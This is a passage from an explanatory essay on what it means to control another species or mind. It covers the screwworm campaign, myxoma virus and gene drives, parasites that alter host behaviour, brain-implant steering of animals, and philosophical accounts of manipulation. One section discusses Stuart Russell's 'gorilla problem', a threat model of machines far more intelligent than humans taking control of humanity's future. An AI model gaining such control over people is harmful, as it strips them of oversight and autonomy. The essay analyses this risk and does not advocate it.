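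### What there is to control in a species

The claim that humans control another species could be about any of several variables.

| Variable | What controlling it would mean | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers | Keeping the population near a chosen size | Hunters cull deer to a set density |
| Range | Settling where the species lives | A fence keeps foxes off an island of nesting birds |
| Reproduction | Settling how many matings produce young | Officials release sterile males |
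| Genes | Making a genetic variant more or less common | Breeders choose which animals to mate, as they have with cattle and dogs |
| Average behaviour | Changing what members typically do | Foresters put salt licks far from a road, so that deer cross it less often |
| Survival | Settling whether the species continues to exist | A government protects or clears its last habitat |

Controlling one of these variables doesn't guarantee control over the others. A fence can confine animals without limiting their number. A breeder may closely control a flock's genes and still be unable to stop the sheep from straying. Even in the most impressive cases, people have usually controlled only one or two of the variables, within certain borders and for as long as they kept paying for it.

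### The screwworm campaign

The New World screwworm is the larva of a fly. The female fly lays her eggs in an open wound on a warm-blooded animal, and the maggots feed on the living flesh. A severe infestation can kill the animal within a week or two. The Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2026) describes how the United States Department of Agriculture got rid of the fly by interfering with its reproduction. Factories breed flies in huge numbers and sterilise the pupae with gamma radiation, and aircraft scatter the adults over the infested area. A female generally mates only once, so if her mate is sterile, none of her eggs hatch.

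Nobody has to find a single wild fly for this to work. The programme changes the odds that a female meets a fertile male, and a simple model shows how powerful that is. Let *W* be the number of wild females in a generation, with an equal number of wild males, and let *S* be the number of sterile males released. If females mate at random, a share *W* / (*W* + *S*) of the matings are fertile. If each fertile mating leaves *r* daughters that survive to breed, the next generation of females numbers

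*r* × *W* × *W* / (*W* + *S*).

An invented example has *r* = 5, a million wild females, and 9 million sterile males released in every generation. At first 10% of matings are fertile, and the wild population halves to 500,000. The sterile males then compete with fewer wild males, so the same release leaves only about 5% of matings fertile. The wild population therefore falls by a larger proportion each generation, to about 132,000, then 9,500, then 50, and then none.

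The same feature makes the method fragile, because a constant release that can wipe out small incursions indefinitely can still fail completely against a large one. With these figures, 9 million sterile males can shrink any wild population of fewer than *S* / (*r* − 1) = 2.25 million females, but a population of 2.5 million would still grow. If factory-bred males were only half as good at winning mates as wild ones, the threshold would fall to about 1.1 million.

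The US Department of Agriculture produced about 500 million sterile screwworm flies a week during the eradication campaign of the 1960s and 1970s, according to its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). It declared the United States free of the screwworm in 1966, except for Texas, which followed in 1982. The campaign continued south through Mexico and Central America to the Darién Gap in eastern Panama, where the US and Panamanian governments maintained a barrier by continuously releasing sterile flies. They produced only about 20 million a week for this. The barrier limited the fly's range, but the governments never tried to remove the fly from South America or control its numbers there.

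The programme has all the parts of a feedback loop. Officials dye the sterile pupae to tell released flies from wild ones in their traps, and they shift the releases according to what the traps catch. The programme has also recovered from a disturbance. In 2016 the screwworm appeared among deer in the Florida Keys, and by March 2017 the USDA had declared it eradicated again.

The barrier failed in 2023. The year before, the barrier zone had 621 confirmed cases, the most since Panama declared eradication in 2006. No government has publicly explained the failure, but the contributing factors the USDA has suggested include growth in the number of cattle in Darién, from 64,000 in 2006 to 133,000, and scarcer and worse supplies of some materials for rearing the sterile flies. Some researchers suspect that the factory strain had also become less competitive after years of mass rearing. In the model,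 more cattle would mean more wounds and more wild flies, and a weaker strain would lower the threshold. The factory raised its output from 20 million to 24 million flies a week in response, which would raise the threshold by only a fifth.

The screwworm reached southern Mexico in November 2024, and on 3 June 2026 the USDA confirmed a case in a calf in Zavala County, Texas. KERA News' *Here's what officials are doing to stop the spread* (2026) reported that aircraft were dropping about 4 million sterile flies a week near the border at the time. These were part of a supply of 100 million a week that the USDA was spreading across Mexico and Texas, according to APHIS's *USDA Continues To Lead Aggressive National New World Screwworm (NWS) Response*.

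The USDA reported only four new infestations in August and three in September, so the response seemed to be working. In Marfa Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026), Sonja Swiger, an entomologist at Texas A&M, attributed the low numbers to a summer too hot and dry for the flies. New cases rose to 36 in October and 104 in November, according to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026). By 29 November there had been 191 infestations in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona.

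The heat affected all the flies at once, just as the weather affected all the imaginary commuters, and its effect was large enough to make the releases look successful whether or not they were. It is therefore hard to answer Dahl's question about what would have happened without the releases from the monthly counts. The summer figures were not good evidence of control, and the autumn figures don't prove that the sterile flies had no effect.

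The shortage of flies is better established. By late November the factories in Panama and Mexico were together producing about 200 million a week, two-fifths of the output during the original campaign. Sandra Leyendecker, a veterinarian with the Texas Animal Health Commission, told Marfa Public Radio that there were only enough flies to cover one area while outbreaks appeared in others. After the USDA moved releases towards Arizona and New Mexico, more cases turned up in South Texas.

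A new factory in Texas should open in April 2027 but will need time to reach full production of up to 300 million flies a week. That would bring total weekly output back to about 500 million. Officials also restrict the movement of livestock, which may matter as much. Brooke Rollins, the US agriculture secretary, told reporters in June that the fly travels long distances mainly because people transport infested animals.

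So the United States controlled the screwworm's range in North America for decades. It doesn't control that range now, although it still has the method and the traps, and may soon have enough sterile flies.

### Rabbits and the myxoma virus

Australia started with a far more lethal tool to control its wild rabbits, the myxoma virus, which it released in 1950. The virus is mostly harmless to its natural host, a South American rabbit called the tapeti, but causes a deadly disease in European rabbits. According to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, it spread across the rabbit's entire range in Australia within five years. Mosquitoes carried it from one rabbit to the next, so spreading it didn't require factories or aircraft. The original strain killed an estimated 99.8% of the rabbits it infected.

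Within two years, slightly milder strains had become dominant in the field. They still killed 90–99% of infected rabbits, but many more survived. At a death rate of 99.8%, 2 infected rabbits in 1,000 survive, compared with 100 at a death rate of 90%. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* describes later strains that killed between 60% and 95%, leaving up to 400 survivors in 1,000.

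The milder strains became more common because mosquitoes pick up the virus from sores on a rabbit's skin, so a rabbit that takes longer to die has more chances to pass it on. Strains that were too mild also spread poorly, since the rabbit's immune system could suppress them. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* concludes that this is why moderately weakened strains came to dominate, and adds that much the same happened in Europe after a separate release in France. One of the changes in the virus may have been a mutation, discussed in *Insights into molecular mechanisms of poxvirus evolution and host range*, that greatly reduced its ability to multiply in rabbit cells.

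The Australian authorities wanted the virus to kill as many rabbits as possible, but natural selection favoured whichever strain spread best. At first, virulent strains spread well enough to serve the authorities' aim. Once milder strains spread better, they took over, even though the authorities kept releasing virulent ones.

The rabbits changed too, because the few that survived were more likely to carry genes for resisting the disease, and they passed those genes on. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023) combined 45 years of trials, up to 1995, in which researchers had deliberately infected rabbits with the virus. Resistance rose quickly at first, stayed level for about ten years, and rose quickly again after European rabbit fleas, which people had introduced to carry the virus, became established.

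The virus in turn seems to have adapted to the tougher rabbits. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* reports that strains from the 1990s caused a different disease in laboratory rabbits, in which the immune system collapsed, and that some of these strains killed faster than the original. The paper interprets this as a response to growing resistance in the wild, and *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* also concludes that resistant rabbits probably selected for a more virulent virus. The fatality rates in these experiments come from laboratory rabbits without the wild population's resistance, so they measure how dangerous the virus is but overstate how many wild rabbits it would kill.

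Australia's use of the virus was a partial failure. The virus killed enormous numbers of rabbits, so the authorities certainly influenced the population, but they could not hold it at a chosen level. They also set off genetic changes in two species and had little control over the results.

The screwworm case differs mostly in the tool used. Sterile flies leave no descendants in the wild, so they can't evolve there, but factories have to keep replacing them forever. The virus reproduced across a continent at no cost to its users, but because it reproduced, it could also evolve away from what they wanted.

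### Gene drives

Gene drives involve the same trade-off. A parent normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive is a genetic system that increases this share, so a trait can spread even if it doesn't help the animals that carry it. Suppose one insect in a thousand carries one copy of a drive, insects with one copy pass it to 95% of their offspring, carrying it does no harm, and the insects mate at random. After eleven generations, about two-thirds of the population would carry the drive. With ordinary inheritance, the share would stay at around one in a thousand.

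The Congressional Research Service describes proposals for gene drives that would produce mostly male offspring or make females less fertile, so that the population declines over several generations. Researchers are investigating similar drives for malaria mosquitoes, invasive rodents and some crop pests. Screwworm drives remain experimental, and the eradication programme has not used one. Some drives are designed to fade away, while others could keep spreading through a population without further releases.

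A drive that keeps spreading would need far fewer insects than the sterile-fly programme does, but it would also be harder to adjust or recall after release. Insects might also evolve resistance, as the rabbits did. If a drive makes females infertile, insects with a mutation that blocks it will leave more offspring than those without one. Controlling a population with a gene drive would therefore require people to be able to predict or correct what happens after the gene starts to spread.

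### Gorillas and control over conditions

People decide whether a wild gorilla's forest remains standing and whether hunters may enter it. The gorilla's life may depend on those decisions, even though nobody decides what it eats or where it sleeps. This is control over conditions, meaning control over the habitat, resources or rules on which another party's survival or options depend.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses gorillas to explain why he worries about AI. He writes that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow." His "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

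In Russell's gorilla passage, humans control the conditions gorillas live under. His complaint is about the future of the species, and it would be just as strong if no human ever interfered with a gorilla's daily life. (Elsewhere in the book, he also discusses using AI to change what individual people do.) But his definition of the problem combines supremacy and autonomy, which the gorillas' case shows are separable. Gorillas have lost supremacy, since humans can decide whether they survive, but at least in the wild they have kept a good deal of autonomy and still run their own daily lives.

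It is less obvious that humans *control* the survival of gorillas rather than just affect it. A timber company that fells a forest may wipe out the gorillas there without having any aim that concerns them. Its influence is catastrophic, but the company isn't steering the gorillas towards any outcome. By contrast, a government that could either protect the forest or license the felling has standby control over the gorillas' survival if its decision would determine their fate. It has this control even while it ignores them, just as Ingham's billionaire controls his newspaper while leaving the editors alone.

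However, control over a species' conditions requires a particular controller, and humanity often isn't one. A minister may want to save the gorillas but be unable to stop poachers, who only want to sell meat and have no wish to see the species disappear. The species' survival could then depend entirely on what humans do, even though no human controls it.

A population also tends to be easier to destroy than to preserve. People with enough guns and chainsaws could almost certainly exterminate the gorillas, but to guarantee the gorillas' survival they would have to deal with disease, war and every future government. A party that can reliably destroy another but can't reliably preserve it has only partial control over its conditions.

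*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do, and attributes humans' power over other species to human intelligence. The screwworm and the rabbits suggest that intelligence is only part of the explanation, since a large advantage in intelligence gives much more control over some species than over others. Humans are far more intelligent than flies, yet since late 2023 they have spent about a billion dollars in emergency funds trying to keep one species of fly out of the United States, so far without success. Gorillas are easier to threaten than flies because they are few, breed slowly and can't live without their habitat.

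The writer Matthew Butterick also thinks the emphasis on intelligence is misplaced. In *Domination*, he quotes the gorilla passage and says he fears an entity that could turn people into domesticated animals grazing in its pasture, not one that is merely cleverer than he is. If it could do this by other means, he argues, its intelligence would be irrelevant. He is right that the danger lies in the control, however the machine acquires it, but his image describes a different kind of control from the gorilla passage. A farmer decides when cattle feed, move, breed and die, while nobody controls a wild gorilla's life in such detail. Russell's problem would arise even if machines let people live as they pleased until their land was wanted for something else.

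In Edge's *Defining Intelligence*, Russell himself calls the comparison inexact, because gorillas did not consciously design humans. The people who build AI systems have an opportunity to set terms for them, which the ancestors of gorillas did not have with the humans who would later decide the fate of their forests.

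## Do parasites and brain implants control the minds of animals?

Some parasites seem to take away even the day-to-day freedom that wild gorillas keep. An infected ant may leave its nest and clamp its jaws onto a leaf, and a stung cockroach may follow a wasp to the burrow where a larva will eat it. Both scientists and journalists call these animals zombies and attribute their behaviour to mind control. Mind control means controlling another's behaviour by directing its perceptions, motives or decisions in ways that bypass its own evaluation.

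A parasite therefore controls its host's mind only if it does two things. It has to change what the host perceives, wants or decides, not just injure the host's muscles or make it ill. It also has to bring the host's behaviour to a particular state, not just disrupt it. The evidence for both is much better in some cases than in others.

### The jewel wasp and the cockroach

The jewel wasp hunts American cockroaches to feed its young. It stings a cockroach first in the thorax, which briefly paralyses the front legs, and then in the head. The cockroach grooms itself for about half an hour and then, for several days, rarely starts walking on its own. The wasp leads it by an antenna to a burrow, lays an egg on it and seals it in. The larva feeds on the living cockroach and pupates inside its body.

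The sting doesn't paralyse the cockroach, which can still right itself, swim and fly (Gal and Libersat, 2010, *A Wasp Manipulates Neuronal Activity in the Sub-Esophageal Ganglion*). A strong enough fright makes it jump on the spot, but it doesn't then run away. When dropped in water, a stung cockroach moves with normal coordination but stops swimming much sooner than an unstung one (Libersat, Kaiser and Emanuel, 2018, *Mind Control*). The venom also affects more than walking. According to *Suppression of host nocifensive behavior by parasitoid wasp venom*, the cockroach doesn't resist when the wasp breaks off its antennae and drinks from the stumps, or when the larva pierces its cuticle.

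Gal and Libersat traced the loss of walking to a cluster of nerve cells in the head, the sub-oesophageal ganglion. They milked venom from wasps and injected it into this ganglion in five unstung cockroaches. They spent an average of 0.1 minutes exploring a new arena, compared with 7 minutes for cockroaches that received salt water. When touched, the venom-injected cockroaches fled 1.5 centimetres instead of 27. Naturally stung cockroaches behaved almost identically. A local anaesthetic in the same ganglion also stopped most walking, and the effect wore off within an hour.

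Later work identified a second target, a brain region called the central complex. Wasps put about 80% of the venom into the brain proper, mostly in and around this region, and Libersat and colleagues report that venom injected there also reduces walking. Rana, Adams and Libersat (2023), in *Parasitoid wasp venom re-programs host behavior*, recorded from the central complex as the venom took effect. Its activity dropped, rebounded for up to 25 minutes, and then stayed low for the rest of the two-hour recording. They also found weaker signals travelling from the head towards the legs, and less activity in a leg muscle. They call this a plausible chain of events, and that caution seems right because they did not measure every link in the same animals.

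The causal evidence is strong by the standards of this field, because a known substance in a known place produces the main change without a wasp. The venom can reduce the cockroach's walking, but it can't make the cockroach go anywhere. The wasp controls where the cockroach ends up by pulling on its antenna, after the venom has removed the drive that would otherwise have made it run off. Part of this is mind control, because the venom works on the cockroach's motivation to walk and not on its legs.

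### The fungus and the ant

*Ophiocordyceps* fungi produce a more elaborate change in the ants they infect, and researchers understand it less well. For *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection* (2011), Hughes, Andersen and colleagues followed infected carpenter ants in a Thai rainforest. Healthy ants of this species nest about 20 metres up in the canopy and come down only along well-defined trails. The infected ones wandered alone over low plants, and convulsions often made them fall off. Healthy ants don't bite leaves, but the infected ones eventually bit into a vein on the underside of a leaf, typically about 25 centimetres above the soil, and died there. The 16 bites the researchers timed clustered around solar noon.

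A stalk later grows out of the dead ant's head and releases spores. Whether this succeeds depends heavily on the ant's position. Dopp and de Bekker (2025), in *Insect circadian plasticity as a proposed target*, describe field experiments in which moving the dead ants stopped the fungus from developing, and changing the light reduced the number of fruiting bodies. The ant gains nothing. As a sterile worker, it could benefit only by helping its relatives, and Hughes and colleagues point out that dying where its relatives forage may harm them.

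Dying alone also doesn't seem to explain the behaviour. *Species-specific ant brain manipulation by a specialized fungal parasite* reports that a North American species of the fungus killed every kind of ant the researchers tested, but changed the behaviour only of those it infects in nature. The fungus can have a fairly wide range of natural hosts, though. *Evaluating the tradeoffs of a generalist parasitoid fungus* describes the same death grip in ants of several genera living in one area, and the height of the bite depended on the host.

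Some of what looks like mind control here is physical damage. *Three-dimensional visualization and a deep-learning model reveal complex fungal parasite networks* (Fredericksen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found that the fungus invades muscle fibres throughout the ant's body but leaves the brain intact. In the heads of biting ants, Hughes and colleagues found wasted jaw muscles, with fibres that had stretched or come loose. This damage explains why the ant doesn't let go, even after death, but not why it bit a leaf vein around noon. Since the fungus stays out of the brain, it probably triggers the bite with a chemical.

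*The First of Us*, a preprint by Beckerson, Werner and colleagues (2025), claims to identify the first such chemical. The team chose a small protein whose gene is about 350 times as active when the fungus is inside a climbing ant as when it grows in culture. Ants injected with the protein spent more time near citronella, a smell that normally repels insects. They also touched other ants with their antennae less often and clustered less with their nestmates.

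These effects fit the early stage of infection, when an ant withdraws from its colony. But the team detected no effect on how the ants moved, and didn't induce climbing or biting. If the result holds up, it explains one early step, while the cause of the climbing and biting, the most famous step, is still unknown.

### *Toxoplasma* in rodents and people

*Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that reproduces sexually only in cats but can live in many other animals, including rats, mice and people. In rodents it forms cysts in the brain. Healthy rodents avoid the smell of cats, but infected ones lose this aversion and may even be attracted to the smell. This should make them easier for a cat to catch, which would carry the parasite into a host where it can reproduce sexually.

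The change probably isn't limited to how mice respond to cats. Madlaina Boillat and colleagues reported in *Cell Reports* in 2020 that infected mice were less anxious and more exploratory in general, and lost their aversion to other predators as well. The mice with the most cysts changed the most, which the team took as a sign that inflammation was responsible.

Researchers have proposed at least two mechanisms. In one, infection raises a rat's testosterone, which alters chemical marks on the DNA in a part of the brain involved in fear. In the other, which Libersat and colleagues describe, the cysts produce an enzyme that the brain uses to make dopamine. Herbison, Lagrue and Poulin (2018), in *The missing link in parasite manipulation of host behaviour*, argue that explanations of the first kind leave out the most important part. On their account, a full explanation needs five steps:

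1. The parasite establishes itself in the host.
2. It releases some substance from an identifiable source.
3. The substance acts on the host's physiology.
4. The host's body chemistry or nerve activity changes.
5. The host's behaviour changes.

Researchers can fill in all five steps for the jewel wasp. For *Toxoplasma* in rats, Herbison and colleagues put question marks against steps 2 and 3. The enzyme would be an obvious candidate for step 2, but they don't list it in their table. Without those steps, nobody can tell whether the extra testosterone is the parasite's doing or part of the rat's own response to being ill. They compare this to knowing that smoking raises dopamine in the brain without knowing about nicotine.

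The evidence in people is weaker still. In 2002 Jaroslav Flegr and colleagues reported that people with the infection had more than twice the odds of having been in a traffic accident. This comparison can't show that the parasite caused the accidents, because people who take risks may also be more likely to become infected, for instance by eating undercooked meat. In a 2016 study, Karen Sugden and colleagues tested 837 members of a New Zealand birth cohort and found little sign that infection was linked to poor impulse control, unusual personality or lower mental ability. Even if the parasite does make some people drive worse, that would be influence without control, because car crashes don't help the parasite reach a cat.

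### Active and passive manipulation

The disagreement over *Toxoplasma* also arises with other parasites. When an infected animal behaves oddly, the change may be an adaptation of the parasite, an adaptation of the host, something that suits both, or what *Behavioral Immunity in Insects* calls a "boring by-product" of infection. For example, crickets infected with hairworms jump into water, where the worms emerge and breed. This clearly benefits the worm, but Cloutier (2013), in the book review *Host manipulation by parasites*, suggests that the cricket, which sometimes survives, may be bathing to get rid of the worm.

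In *Survival of the feces*, Finnerty, Shine and Brown (2018) gave a deworming drug to some cane toads with lungworms and left others infected. The toads that kept their worms chose higher body temperatures, at which the worms produce more eggs, and left their droppings in wetter places, where more larvae survive. So the worms influence the toads, but the experiment leaves open whether the worms evolved to manipulate them. Finnerty and colleagues infer that they did, because the changes help the worms, but they don't know how the worms would do it. Cold-blooded animals often warm themselves when they have an infection, so the higher temperatures could instead be a fever that happens to suit this worm.

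Philip Starks, a biologist at Tufts University, describes two ways a parasite could benefit from its host's behaviour. In active manipulation, the parasite produces a specific signal that directs the behaviour. In passive manipulation, infection triggers a response the host already had, and the parasite benefits from it. Hunger may be one such response. Hafer and Milinski (2015), in *An experimental conflict of interest between parasites*, studied a tapeworm of stickleback fish and concluded that it changes its host's behaviour by draining the host's energy, since hungry animals take more risks.

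*Zombies without puppeteers* (Starks, 2026) applies the distinction to paper wasps infected by *Xenos vesparum*, an insect that lives in the wasp's abdomen. Infected workers desert their nests, gather with other infected wasps, survive the winter and join established colonies in spring, where the parasite can infect the young. Some healthy females also leave their nests early, overwinter in groups and take over other wasps' nests. An earlier study also found that gene activity in the brains of infected workers had shifted towards the pattern in future queens. The parasite may therefore only have to push a worker into a way of life that the species already has.

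Starks's laboratory came across some evidence for this while studying how fighting off a parasite harms a wasp. The researchers used two workers from each of 13 nests. They inserted a sterile piece of nylon, 2 millimetres long, into the abdomen of one, and handled the other in the same way but gave it no implant. Six of the 13 implanted wasps deserted their nests, compared with one of the 13 controls. Nylon can't send a signal, so if it caused the desertions, this part of the behaviour doesn't require a living parasite.

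The result is suggestive at best. An old presentation slide gives a *p*-value of 0.04, but the original analysis has not survived. A two-sided Fisher test on the counts, ignoring the pairing, gives about 0.07. A test that accounts for the pairing would give 0.06 if the one control deserter shared a nest with an implanted deserter, and 0.13 if it didn't. The implanted wasps also seemed to use less energy, but Starks no longer has the full data on this. The controls received no wound, so the puncture alone might have made the implanted wasps leave. Starks presents the experiment as a source of hypotheses and proposes testing a puncture without an implant.

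Starks also suggests looking at how the effect grows with the number of parasites. If the trigger is passive, further parasites should add little once it has been set off, whereas an active signal might have a stronger effect in larger doses. He doesn't claim this test is decisive, and the results from Boillat's mice suggest it isn't. Mice with more cysts showed larger changes in behaviour, but the likely cause was inflammation, which is the host's own response.

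Active and passive manipulation can also occur together, and a fungus that infects fruit flies may be an example. Infected flies climb shortly before they die, which helps the fungus spread its spores. Elya, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2023), in *Neural mechanisms of parasite-induced summiting behavior in ‘zombie’ Drosophila*, found that the main change is a burst of movement that begins about two and a half hours before death. The burst was just as strong when the flies were on level ground and couldn't climb. When the food was at the top of the enclosure, the flies had been feeding there, and on average they moved down. So the climb is mostly a burst of movement that tends to take the fly away from wherever it was.

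Elya and colleagues then transferred blood fluid from climbing flies into other flies, which also became restless, so something in the fluid seems to cause the behaviour. But the burst of activity also depended on the fly's own clock neurons and on the gland that makes one of its hormones. If the substance comes from the fungus, it is a signal that sets off a response the fly already had.

Calling the hosts zombies makes it easy to overlook these possibilities. Starks cites a 2020 paper by the parasitologist Jean-François Doherty, *When fiction becomes fact*, which warns that describing parasites in human terms can hide how complicated their effects are. Herbison and colleagues argue that a story about why a change would help the parasite can't show how the change came about. Neither argument rules out control, and the jewel wasp meets the standard that both imply. But in most of the other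 cases, researchers have shown at most that the infection changes the host's behaviour in a way that helps the parasite.

### Steering animals with electrodes and light

People have also steered animals through their nervous systems, and in these cases both the signal and the goal are known. In *Rat navigation guided by remote control* (2002), Sanjiv Talwar and colleagues implanted electrodes in the brains of rats. They cued a left or right turn with a pulse in the area that handles touch from the whiskers on that side, and rewarded a correct turn with a pulse in a reward pathway. After training, an operator with a laptop could guide the rats over obstacles and into brightly lit open spaces, which rats normally avoid.

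Steering the rat this way is more like riding a horse than working a puppet. The whisker pulse was a cue the rat had learned, like a pull on the rein, and the rat placed its own feet. The reward pulse is closer to mind control, because it made each turn rewarding wherever it led. It bypassed the rat's judgement about whether a bright open space was a good place to be.

Park and colleagues (2018), in *Medial preoptic circuit induces hunting-like actions to target objects and prey*, used light to act on a motive more directly. They switched on neurons that drive mice to pursue prey, and the mice chased whatever object was in front of them. While the light made a mouse want to chase an object attached to its head, the researchers moved the object to lead the mouse along a set route.

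Electrodes can start a cockroach walking, which is the opposite of what the wasp's venom does. *On the Role of the Head Ganglia in Posture and Walking* describes experiments in which electrical stimulation of the central complex, a region of the brain, had this effect or changed how the cockroach walked. Carlos Sanchez and colleagues (2015), in *Locomotion control of hybrid cockroach robots*, instead stimulated a nerve centre in the thorax, using a small radio-controlled backpack. The cockroaches responded as intended about 60% of the time.

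That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the cockroaches would have done anyway. If a cockroach would have turned left 30% of the time without a pulse, the operator's power over the turn is 0.3 by Dahl's measure. If it would have turned left half the time, the operator's power is only 0.1.

The operators differ from the parasites mainly in the range of their control. The person guiding a rat can send it left or right as she chooses, so she meets Dennett's requirement of being able to produce whichever state she wants, at least for the rat's direction. The fungus can bring an ant to only one kind of place, and it isn't clear how reliably it does that. Hughes and colleagues began with ants that were already wandering in the undergrowth, so their observations don't show how many infected ants never get there.

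### Does a parasite have a goal?

A fungus has no intentions, but it can still control an animal if it has a built-in target, as a thermostat does. Natural selection might have given a parasite such a target.

In 1982, the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins argued that an organism's phenotype, the set of traits its genes help to produce, can include things outside its body. He called this the extended phenotype. A beaver's dam is partly a product of beaver genes, and an ant's death grip may likewise be a product of fungal genes. Hughes and colleagues take the idea literally and describe the infected ant as "a fungal genome expressing fungal behavior through the body of an ant."

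The best evidence that a parasite's genes can alter its host's behavior comes from viruses that make caterpillars climb before they die. Elya and colleagues describe experiments in which disabling a single viral gene stopped infected caterpillars of two moth species from climbing. In some other pairs of virus and insect, the gene isn't needed for climbing.

A parasite can have an extended phenotype without controlling its host. An extended phenotype requires that the parasite's genes affect the host, and manipulation also requires that selection favoured those genes because of that effect. A parasite could meet both conditions by giving the host a single push that the parasite can't correct afterwards. Selection would make the push more accurate over many generations, because fungi whose hosts die in the wrong place leave fewer descendants. Evolution itself has no goal or direction, as Cloutier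 notes, but it can still produce an organism with a built-in target. Whether it has done so depends on how that organism responds when something goes wrong.

The jewel wasp does respond. When Gal and Libersat removed the sub-oesophageal ganglion from cockroaches before the attack, the wasps kept their stingers in the head for an average of 196 seconds instead of 39. Cutting the nerves behind the ganglion but leaving it in place made no difference. The wasps were evidently feeling for the ganglion and kept searching when they couldn't find it. The wasp then leads the cockroach to a burrow, so it has a goal and uses feedback at more than one stage to reach it.

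It is less clear whether fungi control their hosts. Infected ants that fell off a plant always climbed another, which looks like the correction of an error, but the ant's own nervous system could produce this behavior if the fungus only made the ant restless. In a 2025 preprint, *Evidence that Entomophthora muscae controls the timing of host death*, Torres Ulloa, Roy and colleagues found that infected flies went on dying in a rhythm of about 21 hours without any cues from their surroundings, and that mutations in the flies' own clocks didn't change this. This suggests that the fungus has its own clock, which determines when the fly dies. However, following a fixed schedule doesn't involve correcting for disturbances.

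Researchers could test whether the ant fungus controls where its host bites by moving infected ants to the wrong height, or shading the plants around them, and seeing whether the ants still end up in the right place. If they did, researchers would then have to find out whether the fungus had changed what it released or the ant had found its own way back.

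## Can one agent control a human mind?

No known venom does to a person what the jewel wasp's venom does to a cockroach. People mostly influence one another's minds from the outside, through arguments, threats, lies and companionship. Whether any of this is mind control depends on how it affects the other person's judgement and how reliably it works.

### Persuasion, coercion, manipulation and mind control

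Suppose a man wants his aunt to sell her house. He could persuade her rationally, by showing her a surveyor's report on the roof. He could coerce her, by threatening to hurt her if she stays. He could manipulate her, by lying about burglaries on her street or hiding her keys until she thinks she is too forgetful to live alone. If he had a device that made her decide to sell regardless of what she thought of the house, that would be mind control.

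| Method | Her options | Her beliefs | Her judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational persuasion | Stay the same | Change in response to evidence she can check | Decides the matter |
| Coercion | Get worse, because staying now brings harm | Stay accurate, including about the threat | Works normally, on a worse set of options |
| Manipulation | Usually stay the same | Often become false or lopsided | Takes part, but goes wrong |
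| Mind control | May stay the same | May stay the same | Plays no part |

The line between coercion and manipulation comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes him as writing that manipulation doesn't interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". An aunt who sells under threat may be reasoning perfectly well, since selling is the best option she has left. Coercion can therefore give one person nearly complete control over what another does, without any control over her mind.

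### Three theories of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Some hold that manipulation bypasses reason, as a subliminal advertisement would if it could make people buy a drink without their noticing any message. Taken literally, this definition excludes guilt trips and nagging, because their targets do think about what to do. A looser version counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, including dressing up for a job interview, since one good suit is hardly evidence of what a person is like every day. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence. Their definition excludes a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone, because he hides neither what he is doing nor why.

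A second group treats manipulation as trickery. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, the manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them, for example by making a belief false or a fear excessive. Shakespeare's Iago does this when he makes Othello suspect his wife. But most people would also call it manipulation if a man truthfully told a friend that he would sulk for a week unless she lent him her car, even though she would believe nothing false. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls trickery the most influential account and argues that it fails too.

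The third theory is that manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who lets a patient know that he will be upset if she refuses a drug. She isn't convinced that she needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Iago is a counterexample, because he manipulates Othello without pressuring him. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers who discuss this kind of pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

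Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure covers the examples, but doesn't explain what the two have in common. In 2025 Noggle proposed that both work by getting the target to make a mistake. With pressure, the mistake is giving in against one's better judgement. This seems doubtful for the doctor's patient, who may have sensibly decided to take a pill to keep a good relationship with her doctor. Shlomo Cohen argued the same year that no definition will work, because manipulation is a cluster of features that different cases share to different degrees.

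The important cases for the question of mind control are those in which an agent deceives a person or bypasses her judgement. Pressure works more like mild coercion, because it mainly makes it more unpleasant for her to refuse.

None of these theories requires manipulation to succeed reliably, and often it doesn't. The power of hypnosis and subliminal messages is "almost certainly wildly exaggerated", according to the Stanford entry. Better-supported techniques tend to have modest effects. There is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% survive it than when told that 10% die. A surgeon who always uses the first wording may raise the share of patients who agree, but like the railway that cuts its fares, he can't determine what any one patient will do.

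### Professor Plum

Philosophers who write about free will usually imagine a much stronger kind of control, in which someone reprograms a large part of another person's mind. They want to know whether a person can be responsible for decisions that have causes outside his control. Determinism is the view that every event, including every decision, follows inevitably from earlier events and the laws of nature. Compatibilists believe that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. Derk Pereboom's four-case argument is meant to show that compatibilists are wrong.

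*Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) sets out four cases in which Professor Plum decides to murder Ms White for selfish reasons. In each, he meets the conditions for freedom that various compatibilists have proposed. His action comes from his character, he wants to have the desire that moves him, he responds to reasons, and he can understand and apply moral reasons. The cases differ only in how he came to his decision.

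1. A team of neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts to deliberate, they press a button that makes him reason more selfishly, knowing that this guarantees he will decide to kill White. He would not have killed her otherwise.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they do not intervene afterwards.
3. Plum's family and community trained him so strictly that he reasons in the same way.
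4. Plum is an ordinary man in a world where determinism is true.

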